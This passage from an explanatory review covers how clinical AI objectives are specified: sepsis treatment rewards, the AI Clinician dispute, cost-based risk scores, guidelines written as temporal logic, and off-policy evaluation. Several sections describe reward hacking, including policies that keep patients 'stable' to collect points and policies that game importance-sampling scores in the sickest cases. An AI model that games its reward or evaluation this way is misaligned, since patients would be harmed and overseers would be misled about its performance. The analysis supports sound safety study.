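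Researchers disagree about which definition is better. The developers chose 90 days because longer-term survival is what matters to patients. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, count only deaths before discharge from intensive care, because a system can't control what happens 60 days later. If it loses points for such a death, they argue, it may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Both arguments are reasonable, but only the second considers what a system can learn from.

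### Reward hacking without experiments

The AI Clinician learned "offline", from a fixed set of old records, and never treated anyone, so it could not find a reward hack by trial and error. It could still score highly for bad treatment by exploiting errors in its estimates.

Suppose five treatments each give patients in some state an 80% chance of survival, and the records contain only five patients for each treatment. The chance that all five patients on a given treatment survived is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that this happened for at least one treatment is about 86%. The system would probably recommend a treatment that looked perfect but was no better than the others. If the only treatment with five survivors happened to be a harmful one, the system would recommend it. Leaving out rare transitions reduces this problem, but five cases is a low threshold.

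Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They offered this as evidence that the system avoids eccentric advice. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, the system recommended something that doctors had done at most one time in 20. Some of these recommendations may be real improvements that few doctors had noticed and others may be luck, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

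### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues wrote that account partly to answer *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), which pointed out an odd result in one of the original paper's graphs. The developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of giving nobody fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Taken literally, this result means that intensive care doctors should withhold both treatments from all septic patients.

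The team's scoring method explains this result. They could not try a policy on patients, so they scored it on past patients, giving the most weight to those whose doctors had happened to do what the policy would have done. For the no-drug policy, those were patients well enough to need no drugs, and most of them survived.

Jeter and colleagues argue that the same distortion makes the AI Clinician look better than it is. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors. But that patient carries almost no weight in the evaluation of a policy that would have chosen a very different treatment, whether that treatment would have helped or harmed. A policy could therefore "game the system" by recommending different treatment from the doctors' in the hardest cases.

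Komorowski and colleagues accept the explanation for the no-drug policy but deny that it applies to theirs. They say the same bias would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no treatment most of the time, whereas it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. This shows that the system didn't simply learn to withhold drugs, but its score could still be distorted. The critics also overstate how the system could have learned to exploit the scoring, because the training calculation didn't use those scores. But the developers used them to choose the best of the 500 versions, which could have favoured a version that disagreed with doctors about the sickest patients.

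Jeter and colleagues' other main objection is to the AI Clinician's reward. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes, but the reward doesn't count this. The critics built their own version with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They show one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 for many hours while their version recommended nothing. They also worried that the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure, because a four-hour average can hide a collapse that a vasopressor has already reversed.

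The developers replied that little can be learned about their model from a different one trained on less than a third as many patients. They also considered the example patient unusual, because the real doctors had done little about a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours. On the reward, they pointed out that trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve a patient's measurements can reduce survival. They cite a trial of ventilator settings for patients with damaged lungs, in which patients given larger breaths had better oxygen levels at first but were more likely to die.

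The developers have the better argument about the goal. Nobody wants a normal blood pressure for its own sake, and a system rewarded for it might pursue it at the patient's expense. But the critics are right that learning from survival alone is difficult. A patient may receive 18 combinations of fluid and vasopressor over three days and then die of something unrelated, and the system can learn very little from a single reward of −100 at the end about which of the 18 was wrong. Averaging out such deaths takes a great many patients, and some of the 750 states contain few.

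Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and that the model could have learned some incorrect decisions, including some for patients with normal blood pressure. They said it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes how some of them later retrained the model with penalties for unsafe decisions.

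### Rewarding improvement along the way

Most later researchers have tried to give the system more frequent feedback. The usual source is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, used it to study heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, in surgical patients with sepsis. Their basic reward at each step is:

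r = SOFA now − SOFA at the next step

If a patient's SOFA score improves from 9 to 7, the reward is 2 points. If the patient dies, the final reward is −15. The system gets feedback every four hours, but these rewards also determine how much improvement in organ function can offset a death. Suppose treatment X causes two more deaths per hundred patients than treatment Y, but lowers the average SOFA score by 0.4 points more. The extra deaths reduce the average reward by about 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points, so X still scores 0.1 higher. Few doctors would choose X, and a developer who picked −15 because it seemed large may not realise that the system would.

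Scores that doctors designed for another purpose can also produce odd results when used as rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that a fall in platelet count from 149 to 102 leaves the SOFA score for platelets at 1, while a fall from 102 to 99 raises it to 2. The system is therefore penalised a point for the smaller fall and nothing for the larger one. They replaced the steps in the score with smooth curves, which solves that problem.

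A more serious problem for fluid and vasopressor policies is that SOFA counts treatment as a sign of illness. On the standard scale, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor scores 1 for circulation, while a patient on any dose of noradrenaline scores at least 3. Starting noradrenaline therefore worsens the score by at least 2 points, even if it restores the patient's blood pressure. This makes sense for measuring illness, because patients who need vasopressors are usually sicker, but using the score as a reward penalises a policy for giving the treatment.

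Rewarding good measurements can lead to another kind of hacking. Xu and colleagues give the example of a rule that awards a point whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. If the rule applies every hour, the system earns 48 points for a patient held in that range for 48 hours, but only 12 for one who recovers and leaves after 12 hours. The system scores highest by keeping patients stable without letting them leave. It can also earn points by giving large doses of vasopressor that hide a patient's decline.

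To prevent this, Xu and colleagues reward changes in the patient's condition and charge for treatment. They had a language model write the reward function, whose basic form is:

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ measures how healthy the patient's readings look, and C(a) measures how intensive the treatment is. λ sets how much Φ must rise to offset one unit of treatment. If Φ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the system receives a reward of about 0.3 once. If Φ then stays at 0.7, the system loses slightly because γ is less than 1. Φ also shrinks over time to discourage long stays, and it gives less weight to old measurements.

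They compared this reward with three simpler ones on 7,501 septic patients, using the same 25 treatment combinations. One of the simpler rewards counted only survival, another only SOFA, and the third combined measurements with survival. Among patients who survived, the survival-only policy matched the doctors' choice 25.4% of the time, and the others matched it 27.5% to 27.7% of the time. Policies trained on the simpler rewards tended to recommend higher doses than the policy whose reward penalised treatment.

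Xu and colleagues also estimated how well each policy would do, on a scale where higher is better:

| Policy | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.5 |
| Survival only | −45.3 |
| Survival and measurements | −17.7 |
| SOFA only | −13.1 |
| Reward written by a language model | −12.4 |

The team concludes that rewarding stabilisation is more reliable than rewarding survival. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they scored them all with another reward function, generated by a different language model (DeepSeek-R1). The policy trained only on survival wasn't trained to do well on this scale, and the doctors, who came last, weren't trying to maximise it either. The ranking may therefore reflect how closely each reward resembles DeepSeek's, and it is weak evidence about which policy would keep more patients alive. The evidence for reward hacking is also indirect,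 because the team inferred it from scores and doses and did not trace what would happen to individual patients.

### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

Another option is to define a good result using doctors' own accounts. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing what happened and how well the patient recovered. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score each stay from these summaries, on a scale from 1 (sudden and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (survival with good recovery). Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The model's score exactly matched a clinician's 72% of the time, compared with 74% agreement between two clinicians.

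The team then trained a second model to give points for each combination of state and treatment, so that stays with better summaries would have higher totals. If R(i) and R(j) are the totals for two stays, the model's probability that stay i was the better one is:

P(i better than j) = exp R(i) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j))

Training adjusts the points until these probabilities match the order of the scores. This gives a reward for every four-hour step, as with SOFA, but nobody has to choose how many points a platelet count or a death is worth.

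On 25,370 intensive care stays, Tan and colleagues trained policies in the same way with four different rewards. They then checked whether patients did worse when their doctors' treatment differed more from what each policy recommended. This table gives the change for each standard deviation of extra disagreement:

| Reward | Odds of dying in hospital | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Fluid given per four hours |
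|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 | +18 ml |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 | +17 ml |
| Vital signs (NEWS2) and survival | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32 ml |
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 | +61 ml |

The policy based on summaries did about as well as the survival-only policy on mortality, and was more strongly associated with quick recovery and light treatment. It favoured minimal treatment for less severely ill patients and recommended moderate fluid for the sickest, with vasopressors in selected cases. The doctors had mostly used low doses whatever the severity. Tan and colleagues interpreted their results as a sign that survival-based rewards lead to more aggressive treatment. They found the same pattern, with smaller differences, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

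The team acknowledges that these are associations. A policy that recommends little treatment will disagree most with doctors who are treating heavily, and doctors treat heavily when a patient is very ill. Its disagreement with doctors would therefore be strongly linked to bad outcomes even if its advice were useless. The link with fluid is almost automatic. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how they deteriorated later.

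There is still a written specification, now in the instructions to the language model that scores the summaries. Under these instructions, a patient who leaves for hospice or has chosen comfort care gets 3 out of 5, less than a patient who recovers with lasting disabilities. For somebody who wanted to stop treatment, hospice may have been the best result available. The instructions also rank a sudden death below a prolonged one, to identify deaths that doctors might have prevented. But a policy could in principle earn a better score by prolonging an unavoidable death.

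A summary may mention that the patient refused a ventilator, but the reward model receives only the 48 variables and the treatment. The notes improve the description of a good recovery, but the system still cannot identify which patients want something else.

### Predicting cost in place of need

The same kind of substitution can do harm in software that doesn't recommend treatment or maximise anything at the bedside. US health systems buy algorithms that identify patients with complex health needs so they can offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, of a type that affects millions of people. Health need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost. This seems reasonable, because sick people generally cost more and insurers already have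 the figures.

But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Suppose cost equals need multiplied by access. A patient with a need of 7 and full access has a cost of 7. A patient with a need of 10 who gets only 70% of the care that others would get also has a cost of 7. The algorithm gives them the same score and is right about both costs, so a more accurate prediction of cost would not help the second patient.

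In the US, health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because access to care is unequal. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. With a fixed number of places, the algorithm was selecting fewer than two in five of the Black patients who should have received a place.

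The team also tested the effect of changing the label. They trained new models on the same records with the same method, one to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model. The team then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

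### When is a proxy good enough?

Almost every measurable goal in medicine is a proxy, so developers can't avoid proxies altogether. A usable proxy has to relate to the real goal in the same way for all the patients the system compares. Cost fails because the same illness costs less in a patient with poor access to care. SOFA fails when a system uses it to compare patients on and off vasopressors. Developers can often detect such failures in existing records if they have a separate measure of the real goal. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had data on patients' illnesses as well as their costs, whereas checking the algorithm's predictions against cost alone would have shown nothing wrong.

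A proxy must also remain a good sign of the intended outcome after the system starts acting on it. Blood pressure is a useful sign of recovery when doctors are treating the whole patient, but much less useful if a system can raise it directly with a drug that may do harm elsewhere. Old records are a poor guide here because they show how the proxy behaved when nobody was maximising it. Trials like the ventilator trial, which measured oxygen levels and deaths under both treatments, can settle the question.

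A proxy may suit one use but not another. Predicted cost works well for planning next year's budget, where money is the real goal. For sepsis treatment, 90-day survival is a better reward than blood pressure or SOFA, because a system can't raise actual survival without keeping people alive. But survival is still the wrong goal for a patient who has asked for comfort care, however accurately the system predicts who will live.

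## Can clinical guidelines be turned into rules a machine can check?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one score can write rules for each stage of treatment, such as when a vasopressor must start and what blood pressure it should achieve. A program could then check every patient's treatment against them, minute by minute. Clinical guidelines look like a good source of such rules, because much of their advice already has the form "if this, do that".

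### Three recommendations as formulas

For low blood pressure caused by sepsis, Prescott and colleagues suggest giving fluid first, "followed by vasopressor support if hypotension persists". For septic shock, they recommend an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mm Hg, but suggest 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 and over.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◊ means "at some point". Numbers in brackets limit either symbol to a period, so ◊[0, 30] means "at some point in the next 30 minutes". Let m be the patient's MAP and f the fluid given so far, and let v = 1 while a vasopressor is running. The advice on vasopressors becomes:

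□( (f ≥ V and □[0, d] (m < L)) → ◊[d, d + r] (v = 1) )

In words, whenever a patient has had at least V of fluid and their MAP stays below L for d minutes, a vasopressor must be running at some point in the next r minutes. The advice on targets becomes:

□( v = 1 → ◊[0, s] (A ≤ m ≤ B) )

Whenever a vasopressor is running, MAP must be between A and B at some point in the next s minutes. To run these rules, a program needs a number for every letter that the recommendations leave open:

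| What the program needs | What the recommendations supply |
|---|---|
| L: how low counts as hypotension | No fixed value. The accompanying text has examples: MAP below 65, systolic (peak) pressure below 90, or systolic pressure "markedly below" the patient's usual level |
| V: how much fluid comes first | Nothing here, though a separate recommendation suggests at least 30 ml/kg in three hours |
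| d: how long the pressure must stay low | Nothing |
| r: how soon the vasopressor must start | Nothing |
| m: a cuff or a line in an artery, one reading or an average | Nothing |
| A and B: the target range | 65, give or take a margin such as 5; or 60 to 65 for older patients |
| s: how long the drug has to work | Nothing |

Filling in the examples from the text causes a problem. If L is 65, a 70-year-old with a MAP of 62 after fluid has hypotension, so the first rule requires a vasopressor. But 62 is within the target range for that patient's age, so a doctor would probably see no need for the drug. The developer could lower L to 60 for older patients, which is sensible but isn't in the guideline.

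The first formula also doesn't require fluid first, since a vasopressor started on arrival would satisfy it. Adding "no vasopressor until f ≥ V" would fix the order but forbid starting both treatments at once, which the panel says may be right in unstable shock "on a case-by-case basis". Clinicians are supposed to recognise unstable shock by examining the patient for signs such as mottled skin, an ashen appearance and confusion, so the rule needs an exception that a person has to switch on.

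### Two encodings, one patient

Researchers who study old records face the same problem, because they must decide when each patient's shock began. *Timing of vasopressor initiation and mortality in septic shock* counted hypotension as persistent if it continued after more than 2 litres of saline. *Early versus delayed administration of norepinephrine in patients with septic shock* used 30 ml/kg. Both definitions are defensible, since a fixed volume is easier to count and one based on weight accounts for body size.

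Suppose a developer uses each definition in turn to set V. If a 90-kilogram patient has had 2.2 litres and still has a MAP of 58, the program requires a vasopressor under the first definition, but under the second it waits until the patient has had 2.7 litres. For a 50-kilogram patient who has had 1.8 litres, the results are reversed, because 30 ml/kg is only 1.5 litres. Neither rule is therefore consistently more cautious. The two thresholds are the same for a patient of about 67 kilograms, so a tester who tried only patients of roughly average weight could easily miss the difference.

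### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The gaps in the table have different causes. *Vagueness and Ambiguity in Communication of Case Management* defines a word as ambiguous if it has several possible meanings, and as vague if the boundaries of its meaning are unclear. Text is underspecified if its meaning is clear but it leaves out a detail the reader needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes all three and gives the example "Jane's sister will come to visit". If Jane has two sisters, we understand the sentence but don't know which one will come.

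"Persists" could mean that the pressure stays low without a break, or that it keeps dropping again after brief recoveries. The formula above uses the first meaning, so if d were an hour, a patient whose MAP rose above 65 for five minutes every half hour would never trigger it. Both studies of vasopressor timing avoided this by also counting patients whose pressure recovered for less than an hour.

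"Markedly below" the usual pressure is vague. A fall from 130 to 80 clearly qualifies and a fall to 128 doesn't, but there is no natural dividing line between them. Drug labels have the same problem. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* gives the example of "impaired renal function" with no cut-off value.

*Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* gives an example of underspecification from a US opioid guideline, which stated that "long-acting agents" are effective for continuous, chronic pain. The guideline did not list which drugs count as long-acting, so the team building the system had to ask pain specialists before writing the rule.

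The guideline panel can resolve an ambiguity by explaining what it meant, and an expert can usually supply a missing list. A vague term may have no correct exact value, so any number chosen for it will be partly arbitrary.

### Forty years of computable guidelines

Early attempts to put clinical guidelines into software date from the start of the 1980s, according to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, and researchers had developed many special languages for the purpose by the early 2000s. Four of the best known would handle the sepsis advice in different ways:

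| Language | What it represents | The sepsis advice in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Arden Syntax | Single decisions, each with a trigger, a condition and an action | When a new MAP arrives, alert the doctor if it is low and the fluid has finished |
| GLIF | A flowchart of actions, decisions and patient states | A fluid step, then a branch to a vasopressor step |
| PROforma | Tasks, including decisions that weigh arguments for and against each option | Low pressure counts in favour of a vasopressor, and unfinished fluid counts against it |
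| Asbru | Plans with time limits and stated intentions | A fluid plan with an earliest and latest finish, and the aim of restoring MAP |

A 2003 comparison found that all the languages it covered could represent a guideline as a plan of actions carried out over time. Translating the guideline's text into such a plan was harder. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* explains that developers had hoped non-programmers could do this, because guidelines had already made much of the knowledge explicit. But *Extracting and transforming clinical guidelines into pathway models* describes the translation as error-prone, since the text can be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent.

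Lacson, Eskian and colleagues (2022), in *Representing narrative evidence as clinical evidence logic statements*, measured how often people produce the same rules from the same text. Four doctors and a medical student turned guidelines on medical scans into if-then statements, which the team compared with a reference version written by experienced encoders. Only 8% of the 261 statements matched it exactly. After two two-hour training sessions, 24% did. The five participants did better when the source was a flowchart or table (26%) than when it was mostly prose (11%).

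A statement that differs from the reference can still be right, because the reference is also one group's interpretation. Two clinicians reviewed 32 statements that differed from the reference and judged that 10 still had the same clinical intent as the guideline. One of these concerned a scan for neck pain that hadn't improved after "adequate conservative treatment". The encoder had added a requirement for an insurance claim for physiotherapy or chiropractic evaluation in the previous 60 days. A doctor might well agree with the reviewers that this left the intent unchanged, but a program would refuse the scan to anyone who had paid for physiotherapy in cash and so had no claim.

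### A sepsis rule in official use

The US already has a detailed official version of the sepsis advice. SEP-1 is a measure that hospitals must report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. Hospital staff review patients' records and decide whether each patient received every required treatment on time. If any step is missing, the patient's care fails the measure.

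SEP-1 fills many of the gaps in the table. Hypotension persists, for example, if two consecutive readings are low in the hour after the fluid finishes. But reviewers kept finding cases that the definitions didn't settle. In *FYI* (2016), an email exchange about the measure, a reviewer noticed that there was no deadline for finishing the fluid and asked whether 16 hours, 48 hours or even several days would do. The reply was that the measure wasn't meant to force rapid infusions and that "each case must be treated individually". Another hospital asked Quality Reporting Center (2019), which publishes guidance on the measure, what to do when the fluid takes seven hours but the window for the check is six. Reviewers also needed a ruling from the center on whether the first or second low reading sets the time at which hypotension began. (It is the second.)

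SEP-1's definition of persistent hypotension also leaves out patients it should include. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) points out that SEP-1 recognises the condition only after at least 30 ml/kg of fluid. A patient who needs vasopressors after 20 ml/kg doesn't meet that criterion for septic shock, however low their blood pressure would fall without the drug. The patient can still qualify through a high lactate level or a doctor's note that mentions shock.

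The team examined the records of 590 patients at four hospitals. For 43% of them, care had failed the measure. These patients were more likely to have arrived confused or without a history of fever or chills, and to have another acute illness. They also died more often in hospital (16.1% against 11.9%). Patients whose care passed had 0.60 times the odds of dying compared with those whose care failed, but after the researchers adjusted for how ill and complicated the patients were, the figure was 1.08, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 1.91. The study is too small to rule out a benefit, but it suggests that the measure suits straightforward cases best and that a failure often indicates a complicated patient more than poor care.

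Despite all this detail, assessing compliance still takes complex chart review and subjective decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review. The review reports that average hospital compliance is about 49%.

### Care pathways as safety specifications

SEP-1 measures care after it has been given, but Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026) propose checking it during treatment, in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*. A clinical pathway is a plan of a patient's care over time, with medication times, measurements and targets. They would translate the pathway into signal temporal logic (STL) and have a robot on the ward check whether the patient is receiving the planned care.

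The design has three parts. Wearable sensors and a smart pill dispenser collect data. A mobile robot visits the patient when a measurement is due and runs the safety monitor. A separate computer system stores data and translates each pathway into formulas that the robot can't change.

Their example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. Each dose should lower the pressure within one to three hours:

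□( pill taken → ◊[1 h, 3 h] (pressure has fallen) )

Systolic pressure should also be between 110 and 140 at each of five daily measurements. For each reading p, the monitor calculates a margin, which STL researchers call robustness:

margin = min(p − 110, 140 − p)

A reading of 125 has a margin of 15, while a reading of 152 has a margin of −12 because it breaks the rule by 12 mm Hg. The monitor can use the margin to rank alerts by severity, and it separately calculates a confidence level that each violation is real. If the patient opens the dispenser again at 21:02, the monitor flags the extra pill as possible tampering, and the robot alerts a clinician and locks the dispenser. A patient who reopened the dispenser because they had dropped the first pill on the floor could presumably trigger the same response.

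Franchini and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to write the formulas, using a library of templates or a tool that clinicians can operate, and base the numbers on guidelines and drug data. STL can't express everything in a pathway, so the monitor needs separate counters for rules such as "five measurements a day". Nobody has yet built the full system or tested it on patients, and the day of readings in the paper is invented.

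They argue that hospitals already have the specification, which is the pathway. This is fair for their example, where a clinician has prescribed the range and the times, but less true of the sepsis advice, where most of the numbers are missing. The margin can show that a MAP of 45 is much further below 65 than a MAP of 64 is, but the developer still has to choose 65 as the threshold.

### Language models as translators

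Language models can now do much of the translation. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, to convert two English cancer guidelines into logical rules. The model first listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original. On average, they judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations completely correct and rated the pancreatic cancer translations higher.

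The model rarely invented anything, and most of its errors were omissions, such as leaving out the word "urgent". It also had trouble with the order of events. When the advice was to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, it consistently failed to treat the drainage as a separate step. The instruction "fluid first, then vasopressors" also depends on order.

The team then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 written cases. About 89% of the recommendations were correct, but the system missed 23% of those it should have made, mostly because the language model had extracted the wrong facts about the patient. The rules also treat anything not in the record as false. One sample rule recommends a scan for people with pancreatic abnormalities and no jaundice, so it would also apply to a jaundiced patient if nobody had recorded the jaundice.

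Some advice is lost when guidelines are turned into rules. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that turns recommendations into short computer programs and discards any recommendation it can't express as a condition and an action. Advice to consider the patient's context could easily be lost this way, and a user who saw only the programs wouldn't know.

Once the rules exist, either a program or a language model can apply them. Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, have a language model work through a guideline's decision tree step by step. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested using a program instead. They had two leading models draft the rules as code, which they then checked themselves. A small language model read each patient's record, and an ordinary program applied the rules. On one set of cases, this approach reached the right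 conclusion 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the best method that had the same small model make the decision. On another set, the difference was less than half a percentage point.

These models had about eight billion parameters, so a larger one might apply the rules much more reliably. The system was weakest at reading the record. On a set of lung cancer cases, it identified the exact stage of the cancer only 18% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and language. Even a program that applies the rules perfectly will choose the wrong treatment if it starts from the wrong stage.

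### When correct rules conflict

Guideline panels mostly write about one disease at a time, but many patients have several. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial in septic shock that compared a mean arterial pressure target of 65 to 70 mmHg with one of 80 to 85 mmHg. Deaths did not differ, but among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, the higher target reduced the need for kidney support by 10.5 percentage points. The higher target also caused more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The panel did not set a separate target for patients with long-standing high blood pressure.

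Suppose a hospital's kidney specialists nevertheless write a rule that patients with long-standing high blood pressure should have a MAP of 80 to 85. Its heart specialists write another that patients prone to atrial fibrillation should have a MAP of 65 to 70. The trial gives some support to each rule, but no MAP satisfies both for a patient with both conditions. A monitor that checked both rules would raise an alert for that patient whatever the staff did.

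A system that used the margin to choose a target would do something worse. The margin for the two rules together is the smallest of the four individual margins:

min(m − 65, 70 − m, m − 80, 85 − m)

This is highest at m = 75, where it equals −5, so the system would aim for 75. That target breaks both rules, and neither group of specialists wanted it.

Formal rules have an advantage here because software can prove that two of them are incompatible before any patient is affected. Lu and colleagues mention a 2026 conflict solver by Xie and Du among recent projects. But a solver finds only the conflicts that its rules and facts imply. "Give a beta-blocker for a fast heartbeat" doesn't contradict "keep MAP above 65" unless someone has entered the fact that beta-blockers can lower blood pressure. That fact is part of what Jackson calls E, the domain knowledge. Even when a solver finds a conflict,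 someone has to decide whether the kidneys or the heart should take priority for this patient.

Other conflicts appear only when a rule is in use. SEP-1's guidance had to add an instruction to ignore low blood pressure readings taken during dialysis. Dialysis often lowers blood pressure, so a rule that works for other patients can wrongly flag a side effect of treatment as a sign of sepsis.

### Is it worth formalising?

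The best argument for writing formal rules is that it exposes disagreements that ordinary wording hides. At least 80% of the voting members of the sepsis panel had to agree on each new recommendation, but two of them could vote for "if hypotension persists" when one meant ten minutes and the other meant an hour. The formula needs a duration, d, so anyone writing it would notice that the recommendation doesn't give one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could use automatic translation to find such problems while drafting guidelines, since a recommendation that translates badly may be badly worded.

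Precise advice is also easier to follow. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study in which Dutch family doctors followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. This helps only if the advice is right for the patient, and a precise rule such as SEP-1 can fit complicated patients badly.

The main objection is that an exact threshold can imply more precision than the medicine supports. *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, a paper on research priorities, describes the traditional systolic threshold of 90 as arbitrary, and notes that an earlier definition of septic shock put the limit for mean pressure at 60. Hofmann (2021), in *Vagueness in Medicine*, argues that many medical phenomena are themselves indistinct, so borderline cases are unavoidable. Sepehrvand, Pakdel and colleagues (2011), in *Practice guidelines and clinical risk assessment models*, contrast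 the "black or white" cut-offs in guidelines with the "fuzzy" way clinicians think in practice. A program could imitate this by treating a mean pressure of 64 as partly hypotensive, but the developer would still need to set a cut-off on that scale, because a pump must either start the vasopressor or not.

When a guideline leaves out a number, a developer therefore has to choose one for the software, and may not tell anyone. In *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, Gupta and Kastner (2021) advise guideline panels that are vague on purpose to say so and explain why. Developers could similarly record who chose each number and on what evidence. If the record shows that d is 15 minutes because one hospital's doctors thought that reasonable, a second hospital can see that it is free to change the value.

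Only some of the sepsis advice is ready to be turned into rules a machine can check. The MAP targets are numeric and backed by trials, so a program can usefully check them once someone resolves the conflict over older patients. A rule for vasopressor timing needs at least four more numbers, which a hospital can choose but can't yet justify with good evidence. For unstable shock, a rule can at most prompt someone to examine the patient.

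## How can a system be tested when correct behaviour is not fully written down?

A tester can check a rule-based monitor by entering a blood pressure of 58 and seeing whether it raises the required alert. A system like the AI Clinician is harder to test because nobody has written down the right dose for each patient. Comparing its advice with what doctors do is not enough, since the system is only useful if its advice sometimes differs from theirs. When it recommends a vasopressor and the doctor would give more fluid, the advice may be an improvement or a dangerous mistake, and the only sure way to find out is to follow it.

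Burton and colleagues consider the ideal test to be "on-policy evaluation", in which staff follow the system's advice for some patients, give others standard care, and compare the results. This is hard to organise, and hard to justify if the advice might seriously harm someone, so developers have relied mostly on off-policy evaluation. This method uses the records of patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit to estimate how well the system's policy would have done.

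### Importance sampling

The usual method is importance sampling, the weighting described earlier that favours patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain it using sepsis. For N patients, the estimated value of the policy is:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

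R is a patient's total reward, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. The patient's weight, w, is a product with one term for each treatment decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would choose treatment a for a patient in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that doctors would.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and each needs one decision. Doctors give 20 of them a vasopressor, and 15 of those survive. We score survival as 100 and death as −100. To evaluate a policy of always giving the vasopressor, we assign each of the 20 treated patients a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 a weight of 0. The policy's estimated average score is 5 × (15 × 100 − 5 × 100) / 100 = 50, which corresponds to 75% survival.

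This works only under certain assumptions:

- Doctors sometimes did what the policy recommends. If they never gave a vasopressor in some state, the records can't show what it would have done there.
- The researcher knows b, the probability of each treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that this is not the case when human clinicians made the decisions, so researchers have to estimate it.
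- The state includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. For the 1,000 dry and waterlogged patients described earlier, importance sampling would predict 12% deaths if everyone got fluid, when the true figure is 22%.

### Eighteen decisions in a row

The method runs into trouble when treatment involves many decisions. A full AI Clinician record contains 18 of them. Suppose a fixed policy matches the doctors' choice 30% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. The share of records that follow the policy throughout is:

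0.3¹⁸ ≈ 0.0000000004

That is about 4 in 10 billion. The 79,073 intensive care stays on which the developers tested the AI Clinician would almost certainly include no match. If one did match, and doctors chose each of its treatments with probability 0.3, its weight would be about 2.6 billion. If that patient survived, the estimate would exceed 3 million, although the maximum possible score is 100.

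Real records contain more matches than this, because some stays are short and doctors often repeat the same treatment. Gottesman and colleagues still found very few. They trained a policy on records of septic patients and tested it on 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of these had a weight above zero, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. The estimate therefore depends on a few patients with unusually short stays. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

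Researchers can make the estimates more stable in several ways, each with a drawback. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the result between −100 and 100. But it introduces bias when few records match. If only one record matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

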